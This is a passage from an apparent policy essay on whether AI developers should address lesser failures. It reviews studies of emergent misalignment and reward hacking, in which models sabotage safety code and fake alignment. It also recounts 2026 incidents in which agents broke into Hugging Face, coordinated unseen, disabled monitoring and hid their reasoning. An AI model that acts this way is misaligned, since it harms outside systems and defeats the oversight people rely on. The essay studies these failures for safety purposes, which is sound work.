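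Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success with changing the timing of training. They tried different learning schedules on one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned while fitting its training examples equally well. The two results are compatible, because stopping early usually sacrifices a little performance on the task. Together they suggest that a developer under pressure to get the last few points of performance would be most exposed to emergent misalignment.

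Domingues and colleagues tried to measure misalignment more reliably. They note that reported rates depend on the questions, the AI model that grades the answers and the score that counts as misaligned. Some apparently misaligned models may simply have become less competent. Their test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. They used it on eight open models that they had fine-tuned on 13 sets of examples. For each model they left out questions on the subject of its training, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will give more of it. They also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no misalignment.

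The effect is therefore real, but the kind of misbehaviour varies. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different mixtures of misbehaviour. A developer that discovers one lesser failure has reason to look for others, but can't predict from the first which others it will find. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

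Researchers also disagree about why the effect happens. One explanation is that narrow training strengthens a general pattern inside the model, something like a villainous character it can already imitate. Another focuses on the intentions implied by the examples, and a third on the training process. The first would best support the idea of a shared cause, because a single internal pattern would then produce both the insecure code and the talk of eradicating people.

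### Models that learn to cheat in training

Few companies would deliberately train a model on sabotage. Reward hacking is a more ordinary fault, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a training task is graded to score well without doing the task. A model asked to write a program might alter the test so that any program passes. The immediate harm is a bad program and some wasted time, which is far below any severity threshold.

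In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tested whether a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks also starts to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in real training and knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time its scores worsened on every misalignment test the researchers used, although they had not trained it to do anything those tests measured.

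Some of these behaviours matter greatly to the risk of catastrophe. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time, in ways that would have made reward hacking and other misbehaviour harder to detect. When they simply asked about its goals, it pretended to be aligned in its private reasoning in half of its responses. It also cooperated with imaginary criminals. The sabotage is the closest these experiments come to showing a lesser failure directly causing a catastrophe, because a model that damages the tools for detecting misbehaviour makes later failures harder to stop.

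Anthropic's usual safety training, which rewards good behaviour in conversation, only partly repaired the model. It behaved well in ordinary chats but remained misaligned in some agentic tasks. Like BP, a company that tested the model mainly by talking to it would have had a reassuring figure that measured the wrong risk.

The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers chose tasks they knew to be exploitable and told the model about the exploits. They also used invented situations to test for misalignment, and a model may behave differently when the stakes are real. But the tasks came from Anthropic's training, which makes the result more relevant to developers than the work on insecure code.

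An independent team has since reproduced the main result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. They then placed the model in situations where it could blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own role. An automated auditor probed for other misbehaviour. The researchers combined the results into a misalignment score.

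Misalignment rose when the model began to cheat, but not in training runs where it never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also trained the model on a version of the problems without the loopholes, and it stayed comparatively well behaved. This comparison is the most useful for developers because it suggests that fixing an apparently trivial flaw in a coding exercise can prevent much worse behaviour elsewhere.

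### Breaking the link

MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the model's broader misalignment by 75% to 90% by adding one line to its instructions during training, which said that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost every time. They call this method inoculation prompting. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to disobey.

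Reliable inoculation would help the case for a severity threshold, because a developer could tolerate some cheating without risking sabotage. The later evidence is mixed. Jose and Stastny found that inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But they also report that Golechha and colleagues, who repeated the Anthropic experiment in 2026 with other models, saw no measurable benefit from inoculation.

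Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model before the training in which it would learn to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A developer therefore can't assume that a model has absorbed what it was taught just because it can repeat it well.

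Other remedies are only partly effective. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises work on three methods that developers use in production. These methods reduce the rate of misalignment, but some of what remains appears only in particular contexts, and even a harmless prompt can trigger it. Researchers can also still elicit bad behaviour from inoculated models.

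The experiments make a shared cause likely enough that a developer should look for one, but they don't show that lesser failures in general grow into catastrophic ones. MacDiarmid and colleagues started from cheating and Betley and colleagues from deceptive code, which are both closer to sabotage than flattery is. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o falls in between, because it exploited users' ratings much as a cheating model exploits a bad test. There is no public evidence that its flattery spread to anything more dangerous, but OpenAI could easily have checked by giving the model some of the tests for sabotage and deception that it would give a new model.

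### The agent incidents of 2026

Experiments can be compared with real events from 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, counted roughly 700 agents that directly attacked Hugging Face over six days in July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while trying to get past a test of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into the systems of other outside parties and of OpenAI itself, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords.

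When OpenAI first announced its role, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Nobody has reported a death or an injury.

The event was one of several. California says in its complaint that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. OpenAI's agents also wrote roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Anthropic's models had got into three organisations, and Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute said in August it had documented 19 actions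 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, part of a set of cases in which models tried, sometimes successfully, to compromise outside systems.

The table compares four of these events as near misses. The last column is a judgement about what could plausibly have gone differently.

| Event | Known harm | How it could have been worse |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Intrusion into production servers; private code and credentials taken | Agents could have altered models or code that many other companies download |
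| Australian government websites | Access to non-public data | Agents could have changed or published people's records |
| Posts on the German wiki | Disruption of a little-used site | Little risk from the posts themselves, but they let agents coordinate unseen |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Unauthorised access; a harmful package ran on 15 systems | A popular package could have reached thousands of machines |

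None of these events came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and any of them would have needed several further steps to cause thousands of deaths. The attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate for a near miss on the financial measure, because so many companies build on what the site hosts. The wiki did almost no harm and could hardly have done more, but it may have been the most informative event, because the agents were communicating where OpenAI wasn't looking.

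OpenAI had other warnings. In late May, one of its internal teams saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity by agents, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded the attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

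Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's staff presumably deal with many alerts that come to nothing, and they could not have known that this one mattered. That difficulty is a reason to have a rule that stops the test after any unauthorised access, whatever the harm, so that the person on duty does not have to judge at the time. Staff who see an agent break out without causing damage will also tend to conclude that the next escape will be harmless. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, where engineers grew used to damaged seals because earlier flights had survived them.

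There is also evidence that lesser failures and the attack on Hugging Face share a cause. OpenAI's investigation found that its training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. When their assigned tools did not work, some agents tried unauthorised methods and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent copied the answer it was meant to work out for itself and received full credit. This is reward hacking, and the attack looks like the same behaviour on a much larger scale. OpenAI says that the agents were trying to complete their tests, and there is no sign that damaging Hugging Face was a goal in itself.

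In the laboratory, MacDiarmid's model moved from cheating to unrelated misbehaviour, whereas OpenAI's agents seem to have cheated with greater skill and fewer limits. This simpler explanation may be more worrying for a developer that relies on a severity threshold, because the harm grew with the model's ability. The same habit that wastes an engineer's afternoon in a weak model can lead a strong one to break into another company. A developer that waited for severe harm before correcting the habit would be correcting it in its most capable models.

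Direct causation is the hardest of the three claims to establish because no catastrophe has happened, but there are partial examples. During the July events, a different OpenAI model in a separate test used something earlier agents had left behind to gain further access to the company's systems. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California's complaint uses this point, according to the Associated Press. An agent that disables monitoring may do no measurable harm that day, but this lesser failure weakens OpenAI's defence against a severe one, because the company relies on monitoring to catch more dangerous behaviour.

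### Whether OpenAI's framework already required more

Within days of OpenAI's announcement, several critics argued that the company's own Preparedness Framework should have prevented the attack. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High in cybersecurity. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune that the other, unreleased model appeared to have met the definition of Critical. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, thought a plain reading led to the same conclusion. If they were right, OpenAI's promise to halt development applied.

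The facts fit part of the definition well. The agents worked for days without human direction, found a previously unknown flaw and broke into a real company. But one route to a Critical rating requires a model to do this against many well-defended systems, with flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston himself said the flaws used in the attack might not have been serious enough. The other route requires a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal, and people can reasonably disagree about how new this attack was. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models were Critical, but it promised a technical report. Astra's Critical rating in September did not settle whether the July models had already reached that level.

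The rating mattered because the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before one of the models had been released. OpenAI requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", only at the Critical level. If the unreleased model was only High, OpenAI could argue that the framework's strictest duties did not yet apply to its tests. The critics reply that OpenAI was running so many agents inside the company that the safeguards a High model needs for wide internal use should have covered them.

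The critics have the better argument about the framework's purpose, though their argument about its text is weaker. A document meant to prevent severe harm should cover a test that runs hundreds of skilled hacking agents. But a rule tied to lesser failures would have avoided most of the argument. OpenAI knew in May and June that agents were escaping. If it had committed to stopping tests after an escape until it understood the cause, nobody would have needed to decide whether the model was High or Critical.

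### Near misses and the duty to report

California's SB 53 was in force when the attack happened. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's hack and that the law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, considers its narrowing a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047.

Amendments to California's SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly. As a result, a developer that loses control of a model has a clear duty to report it only when somebody dies or is injured. Regulators in other industries often want to hear about near misses because there is still time to act before anyone is hurt. California's legislators gave up much of that benefit, presumably to spare companies from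 reporting trivial events.

SB 53's rule on models that deceive their developer in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe applies even if no one is injured, and it arguably covers the July events. According to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), the agents showed concern about being caught, worked together to avoid detection and planned to "sacrifice" some of the group as a decoy. The rule doesn't cover tests designed to provoke deception, but these tests were meant to measure hacking, and OpenAI had not asked the agents to hide from the company.

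OpenAI could argue that hiding during a hacking test is a natural part of hacking, and that nothing in the episode pointed to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the question. Johnston told Fortune (2026) in September that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". That may be slightly too strong, given the rule on deception, but developers are unlikely to report promptly if their duty to do so depends on such a close reading of the law.

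European law is also unclear on this. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes serious harm to property, but stolen code and credentials may not qualify, and one of the models was not on the market. Any of these rules would be even harder to apply to the wiki posts.

### Voluntary disclosure

There was no clear legal duty to disclose these events, and the public learned about some of them late or from outsiders. Outside researchers published an account of the wiki episode on 4 September, after rebuilding deleted pages from the site's editing history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers suggest that the company had known by June and had cut off the agents' access. If so, OpenAI kept quiet about the episode for more than two months, during which the attack on Hugging Face took place and the company gave its first public account of that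 attack.

Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that the attack felt to outsiders like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the independent investigation. The New York Times reported that the company gave METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, data on only one week of the agents' activity. With one week of data, investigators can describe an attack well but can't establish how long or how often the agents had been misbehaving.

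OpenAI promised in September to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in training, testing and deployment. In November its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had taken several steps, including creating a framework to identify such behaviour. The promise, as stated, covers misbehaviour whether or not it hurts anyone, so it goes much further than SB 53, but it is also easier to abandon. Johnston objects that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and would prefer to expand the law.

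If SB 53's 15-day limit had applied to what OpenAI's internal team saw in late May, a report would have been due in June, several weeks before the attack. It might not have prevented anything, but other developers could have checked their own tests for the same behaviour, and OpenAI's senior staff would have had to read an explanation before signing it. A deadline that starts only when a company finishes its investigation would lose most of these benefits, because the company decides when it has finished.

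OpenAI has since asked for SB 53 to be strengthened to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The word "could" would make the duty depend on what a model might have done, not on the damage that followed. However, a company could comply with such a monitoring rule without reporting what it found.

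The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois AI laws have called for the leading developers to agree on the pace of development, with independent verification, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports. They described the agents' behaviour as a warning shot and said governments were unlikely to act fast enough by themselves.

All of these proposals depend on developers being able to see what their models do. OpenAI's tests of Astra found a substantial decline in how much the model's written reasoning reveals about possible misbehaviour, and signs that the model concealed its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. If that continues, a developer may report fewer near misses each year because it is detecting fewer of them. To show whether its models are behaving better or its monitoring is getting worse, the developer would need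 to publish how well its monitoring works alongside the number of incidents. For example, it could plant known misbehaviour in its tests and report how much of it the monitors catch.

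## A single threshold or duties that rise with severity

A developer that noticed every failure would still have to decide how much to do about each one. A severity threshold imposes no special duties below it, while graded responsibility imposes some duty at every level of severity. Aircraft makers have worked under a graded rule for decades, and their experience offers some evidence of how such a rule works and where it can fail.

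### How aviation grades failures

The rule is section 25.1309 of the American regulations for large aircraft, and European regulations have a close equivalent with the same number. An aircraft maker must identify the ways each system could fail, work out what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people on it, and assign each failure to one of five classes. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen. The table gives the limits from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

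| Class of failure | Effect on people other than the pilots | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in a billion |

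If 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. Over those hours, a failure with the highest probability allowed for catastrophic failures would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once. The maker must also show that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

The lower severity classes require little paperwork, but the maker can't ignore them. The failure of a film screen has no probability limit, but the maker must check that it can't start a fire or disrupt an important system. Minor failures do have a limit, but the maker doesn't have to prove by calculation that it is met, because the FAA assumes that ordinary industry practice meets it.

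The top class starts at two deaths, far below California's threshold of 50 or OpenAI's of thousands. Above that point, the scale gives large disasters little weight beyond their death toll. It allows a failure that kills one passenger once in 10 million hours and one that kills 100 once in a billion hours, so the expected deaths per hour are the same. Compared with a rule that held expected deaths at that level, the scale is 50 times stricter for a failure that kills two people and three times looser for one that kills 300.

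The figure of one in a billion dates from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, includes the derivation. Serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. It seemed reasonable to expect a new design to do no worse, so all its systems together could cause at most one such accident in 10 million hours. Nobody could check that total without analysing every system at once, so the regulators assumed "arbitrarily" that an aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the total equally among them, which allowed each failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

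### What an AI version would need

An AI version would need a unit of use to replace the flight hour, such as a conversation or an hour of an agent's work. Neither is as uniform as a flight hour, since an agent can do far more damage in an hour at a power station than in an hour editing a spreadsheet. The classes would also have to cover harms that don't involve injury, such as deception or lost data.

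Someone would have to set the limits. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the FAA decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable, whereas AI companies mostly set their own limits. Stelling and colleagues found that all 12 companies they assessed scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. A company that doesn't state a limit still sets one through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't easily challenge that limit or notice when the company relaxes it.

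The hardest part is measuring how often models fail. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 conversations, a tester needs about 3,000 representative conversations with no failures. For a limit of one in a billion, the tester would need about three billion. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change a test's result.

Aircraft makers don't test for one-in-a-billion failures. They calculate the rates of such failures from those of more common ones. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if the failures have a common cause, the calculated rate is far too low. Suppose a developer uses one model to monitor another that had the same training and fails once in 100,000 hours. If the monitor misses half of those failures because it has the same blind spots, a failure will go undetected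 about once in 200,000 hours.

However, some of aviation's methods don't require a failure rate. Modern flight software has too many possible states for anyone to test them all, so the FAA accepts planned checks on its requirements, design and code. These checks must be more rigorous when a malfunction could have worse effects. Evacuations vary so much that nobody can work out meaningful probabilities for emergency evacuation equipment, so the FAA exempts it from the probability rule and requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead.

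AI developers could copy both methods now. For example, an agent that can delete a customer's files might need a built-in request for confirmation and a backup it can't reach. An agent that can operate industrial equipment might also need an independent shutdown system and an outside inspection before anyone uses it. The developer would match its precautions to the harm a failure could cause, without claiming to know how often it will happen.

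*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, proposes a compromise on measurement. Developers would estimate probabilities and harms where they could, probably starting with cyberattacks. Minor AI attacks will probably come before major ones, and existing incident-reporting systems would capture many of them. Where uncertainty is too large for useful estimates, developers would write out representative scenarios. A scenario that fully came true would belong in the top tier, and partial versions in lower ones. Developers would rely on capability tests alone only as a last resort.

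The memo mostly discusses the dangers that frontier safety frameworks already cover, but its method also applies to lesser failures. In one of its examples, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable and a 95% chance unacceptable, while for serious harm a 1% chance might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. That scale could bar a developer from releasing a model because of a small harm, if the harm was likely enough.

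### Ten deaths a year or a small chance of 5,000

Suppose a developer discovers two failures. In failure X, a model encourages suicidal users to kill themselves, and ten people die a year, one at a time. In failure Y, an agent might attack a power grid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing 5,000 people. The expected harm is ten deaths a year from X and five from Y.

If nobody fixes either problem, X will kill 10 people a year, or 1,000 over a century, while Y has about a 90% chance of killing nobody in that time and a 10% chance of killing thousands. A threshold set at thousands of deaths applies only to Y, although X has twice the expected harm. If the developer has the resources to halve only one of the risks, halving X saves five lives a year on average, and halving Y saves two and a half.

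A graded rule would let the developer put Y first but would not exempt X. The disagreement is therefore about whether Y is so much worse than its expected harm suggests that the developer should make no binding commitment about X.

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a precautionary principle for catastrophes, which would apply to cases like Y. He argues that regulators should take a catastrophe seriously even if it is unlikely, count its indirect effects, and sometimes pay extra for a margin of safety, while still considering what the precautions cost. He rejects the strongest version of the precautionary principle, which tells regulators to block whatever might cause harm, because blocking things can also cause harm.

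One reason for extra caution is that some losses are irreversible. But every death is irreversible, whether X or Y causes it, so this can't distinguish the two failures at the level of individual victims. Irreversibility matters more if a disaster would prevent a whole society from recovering. Humanity could not recover from extinction, but a country that lost 5,000 people in a winter would recover as a country, however terrible the losses were for the families. Irreversibility therefore supports special treatment for the existential threats in Anthropic's policy better than it supports a threshold of a few thousand deaths.

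Uncertainty about the probability gives Y a stronger claim. Nobody could know that the chance of Y is exactly one in a thousand. Suppose the developer thinks that one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 are equally likely to be the true figure. The average is about one in 270, which raises Y's expected harm to about 18 deaths a year, well above X's. Y's expected harm exceeds X's whenever the average probability is above one in 500. The developer may also be wrong about X, but it will discover that mistake from the number of deaths within a few years, whereas a mistake about Y could go unnoticed until Y happened.

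Y's expected harm may be larger than it looks, which is a reason to give it more weight. This supports grading duties by expected harm, provided the developer includes its uncertainty in the estimate.

When people can't assign probabilities, some philosophers and economists recommend maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Sunstein accepts this in some cases, particularly if the worst outcome is extremely bad and avoiding it requires giving up fairly little. Maximin is much less plausible if avoiding the worst outcome means leaving another danger to kill ten people every year.

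Extinction creates a further problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers could argue that their models are safe, points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem to make the severity infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so a one-in-a-trillion risk would rank as high as a one-in-ten risk, and a developer couldn't use the calculation to choose between two precautions. The paper calls for rigorous risk assessment in each context, which requires the developer to show how the catastrophe could happen and how its safeguards would stop it.

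Sunstein's strongest reason may be that large disasters cause further harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the following year because people drove instead of flying. If Y caused extra deaths in that proportion, its expected harm would rise from five deaths a year to seven and a half, still less than X's. But the war in Afghanistan that followed killed far more people than the attacks did. Y's expected harm would equal X's if Y caused just one further death for each direct one.

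An attack on a power grid could plausibly do that, since hospitals, water pumps and telephones all depend on electricity. The 5,000 deaths in the example might already include some of these effects, so the developer would have to avoid counting them twice. The developer should also consider the indirect effects of X, such as the harm a suicide does to a family.

The risk to each person is also a reason to give weight to X. Suppose X threatens 10,000 vulnerable users and Y threatens 50 million grid customers. Each vulnerable user then has a one in 1,000 chance of dying from X in a year, while each grid customer has a one in 10 million chance of dying from Y. On moral views that compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them together, each vulnerable user has a much stronger complaint than any grid customer. A developer that considers only the size of the worst event asks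 a small group to bear a high risk because the group is small.

Uncertainty and indirect effects could together justify spending more on Y, and Sunstein's principle supports that. But they give the developer no reason to value preventing X at zero, as it would under a threshold.

### Small harms that add up

A case in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes it difficult to dismiss harms just because each is small. A thousand torturers once had one victim each, and each turned up the current on his victim's machine a thousand times, until the pain was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that turns up the current on all thousand machines by one step. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if its own effect is imperceptible.

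A single developer can see that it is responsible for X without Parfit's argument, because the one model it trained causes all ten deaths and the developer can add them up. The argument matters more when many companies contribute to a harm. If 100 companies' chatbots each caused 40 deaths a year, 4,000 people would die, but no company would reach 50 deaths. Each could truthfully say that withdrawing its own chatbot would prevent only 1% of the total.

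In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event destroys or cripples humanity, from accumulative risks. She argues that manipulation, insecurity and other smaller harms from AI systems could gradually weaken public trust, economies and political institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. If she is right, a policy of assessing incidents one at a time could miss a route to the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

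She describes a possible path, but it is hard to say how far any one failure takes a society along it. Societies also repair themselves, for example by passing laws or learning to distrust a bad source. A developer could reasonably reply that a chatbot's contribution to the decline of public trust is too small to base a release decision on. It could still measure how often its model misleads people and publish the result, so that somebody else could add the contributions together.

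Regulators could deal with accumulation as aviation regulators did, by setting a limit for all catastrophic system failures and then dividing it. Suppose a regulator decided that ten chatbot companies together could cause no more than 100 deaths a year, and divided the limit equally. Each company's share would be ten deaths, and Failure X alone would use up one company's share. Setting such a figure would be politically painful, but Caputo and colleagues note that society already accepts risk from all the companies collectively, whether or not anyone adds it up.

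Adding up different kinds of harm is harder. Ziosi and colleagues found no settled method for combining, say, economic losses from cyberattacks with manipulation and breaches of privacy. They also say it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Traditional risk managers sometimes accept a new risk if the designer has reduced other risks by at least as much. That works acceptably when both risks fall on the same people, such as passengers, but not when they fall on different people, since better protection against an attack on the power grid does nothing for a suicidal teenager.

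### Arguments about which side of the line

A threshold gives a company a strong incentive to argue that a case falls below the line. California's law covers a foreseeable accident that could kill 55 people but not one that could kill 45, although even an honest estimate of either toll might be wrong by a factor of ten. The dispute over whether OpenAI's July models were "Critical" was a similar argument about capability. Governments have also not agreed where to put such a line. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) says it is still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

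The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin, which helps a little. The developer has to act before its estimate reaches the limit, in case its tests have missed something or its safeguards work less well than expected. But this mostly moves the argument to a lower number, since the developer can also dispute whether it has reached the margin.

A graded scale has more boundaries to dispute than a single threshold, but less depends on each one because a failure placed in a lower class still carries some duty. Placing a failure too low can still be fatal. Boeing's engineers classed a malfunction in MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, as less than catastrophic, partly because they expected pilots to respond within seconds. That allowed the software to rely on a single sensor, which the rule against single faults would have forbidden if they had classed the malfunction as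 catastrophic. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A 2020 law led the FAA to ask manufacturers for clearer records of how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond.

Even with graded duties, therefore, someone independent still needs to check the classification. Boeing's mistake also shows why developers should be careful about assuming that people will catch a model's errors. If an agent's failure is minor only because a user will notice and stop it, the developer needs evidence that users do notice.

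### The costs of grading

A graded scheme need not overwhelm developers with assessments of trivial faults, or distract them from the worst risks, if less severe failures require less analysis. Aviation works this way. For a minor failure, engineers can usually just review the design and installation. For a major one, they may be able to rely on judgement and experience with similar systems. Hazardous and catastrophic failures need very thorough analysis.

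The bigger difficulty is that models change much faster than aircraft. A developer may alter a chatbot several times in the months an aircraft maker would spend on one modification. For any modification, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how it affects the existing safety analysis, which can be as short as a statement that the analysis still applies. A similar rule would have required somebody to sign a statement, before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, that the update did not make the model's behaviour worse. That signature might have been hard to get, because expert testers were already uneasy, and asking for it would have taken very little effort.

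False precision is a more serious objection. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or to divide resources. The comparison of X and Y uses numbers for both purposes. A developer could put Y's probability at one in 2,000 if it wanted to neglect Y, or at one in 200 if it wanted a larger security budget, and outsiders would struggle to prove either figure wrong. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to quantify.

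Aviation's limit of one in a billion for the probability of a catastrophic failure is partly a guess, because it depends on an arbitrary assumption of 100 possible catastrophic failures. The limit has lasted because the FAA never relies on it alone. Even if a maker calculates a probability below the limit, its design doesn't meet the standard if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA says its probability figures are not targets for accident rates, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed with them, together with fail-safe methods and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service.

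AI developers can't yet point to a record like that, especially for catastrophes that have never happened. They would do better to use numbers for common failures, where they can correct their estimates each month from new conversations, and scenarios and required safeguards for rare ones. A threshold has the same problem with precision, because a developer has to estimate deaths to decide that a capability could kill thousands of people, even though it may not write the estimate down.

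### Harm risked and harm done

Aviation classifies a failure by what it could do, so a dangerous fault stays in the top class even if it has never hurt anyone. Blame often depends on the harm that actually occurs. In the essay *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel compared two equally careless drivers. One gets home safely, while the other kills a child who happens to be in the road. People blame the second driver far more, yet they also believe that nobody should be blamed for what they couldn't control. Nagel thought both beliefs were deeply held and did not claim to reconcile them.

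Bernard Williams, who introduced the term moral luck, considered a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that no bystander could feel, and people would think less of him if he shrugged the death off. Similarly, a developer whose model kills someone despite every reasonable precaution may deserve no blame but still owe the family an explanation and an apology.

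Psychologists have tested how much outcomes affect people's judgements of responsibility. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster told students about a man whose parked car rolled down a hill after its brake failed. They held him more responsible when the accident was more serious, although he had taken the same care. Later experiments had conflicting results, and Walster herself failed to replicate the finding in one of them. Jennifer Robbennolt combined dozens of these studies in a 2000 meta-analysis, *Outcome Severity and Judgments of "Responsibility"*. She found that people on average assign more responsibility when the outcome is worse, though the effect is modest.

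People don't always endorse this tendency when they notice it. In *No Luck for Moral Luck* (2019), Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery asked participants to compare a lucky person and an unlucky one who had behaved in the same way. Most judged the two equally blameworthy. After a real accident, people usually read only about the unlucky case, so they have no such comparison.

There is one good reason to take outcomes into account: they are evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all developers are careless and have a 10% chance of a disaster each year, while the others are careful and have a 1% chance. If an observer knows only that a developer has had a disaster, there is a 91% chance that the developer is careless. But once an investigation has established what precautions the developer took, the size of the harm gives no further evidence of how careful it was.

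Judging a developer by outcomes would give it poor incentives to deal with X and Y. If it ignored Y, it would escape blame in 999 years out of 1,000, and by the time the disaster came the executives responsible would probably have retired. This supports a severity threshold, because a fixed rule about catastrophes can make executives act on a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. But the developer could also escape blame for X, since each death happens separately and its cause is open to dispute. A rule based on the harm a failure risks corrects both problems, as long as it covers X as well as Y.

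## How liability law treats small, large and catastrophic harm

Courts usually order a company to pay only after somebody has been harmed. Developers that leave lesser failures out of their safety policies are relying partly on courts to make those failures costly. If an agent deletes someone's data or a chatbot endangers their child, their chance of recovering their losses depends on what they must prove, what a lawsuit costs and how much the developer can pay.

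### Negligence and the Hand formula

In law, negligence is the failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for what care is reasonable. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with its cargo while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L.

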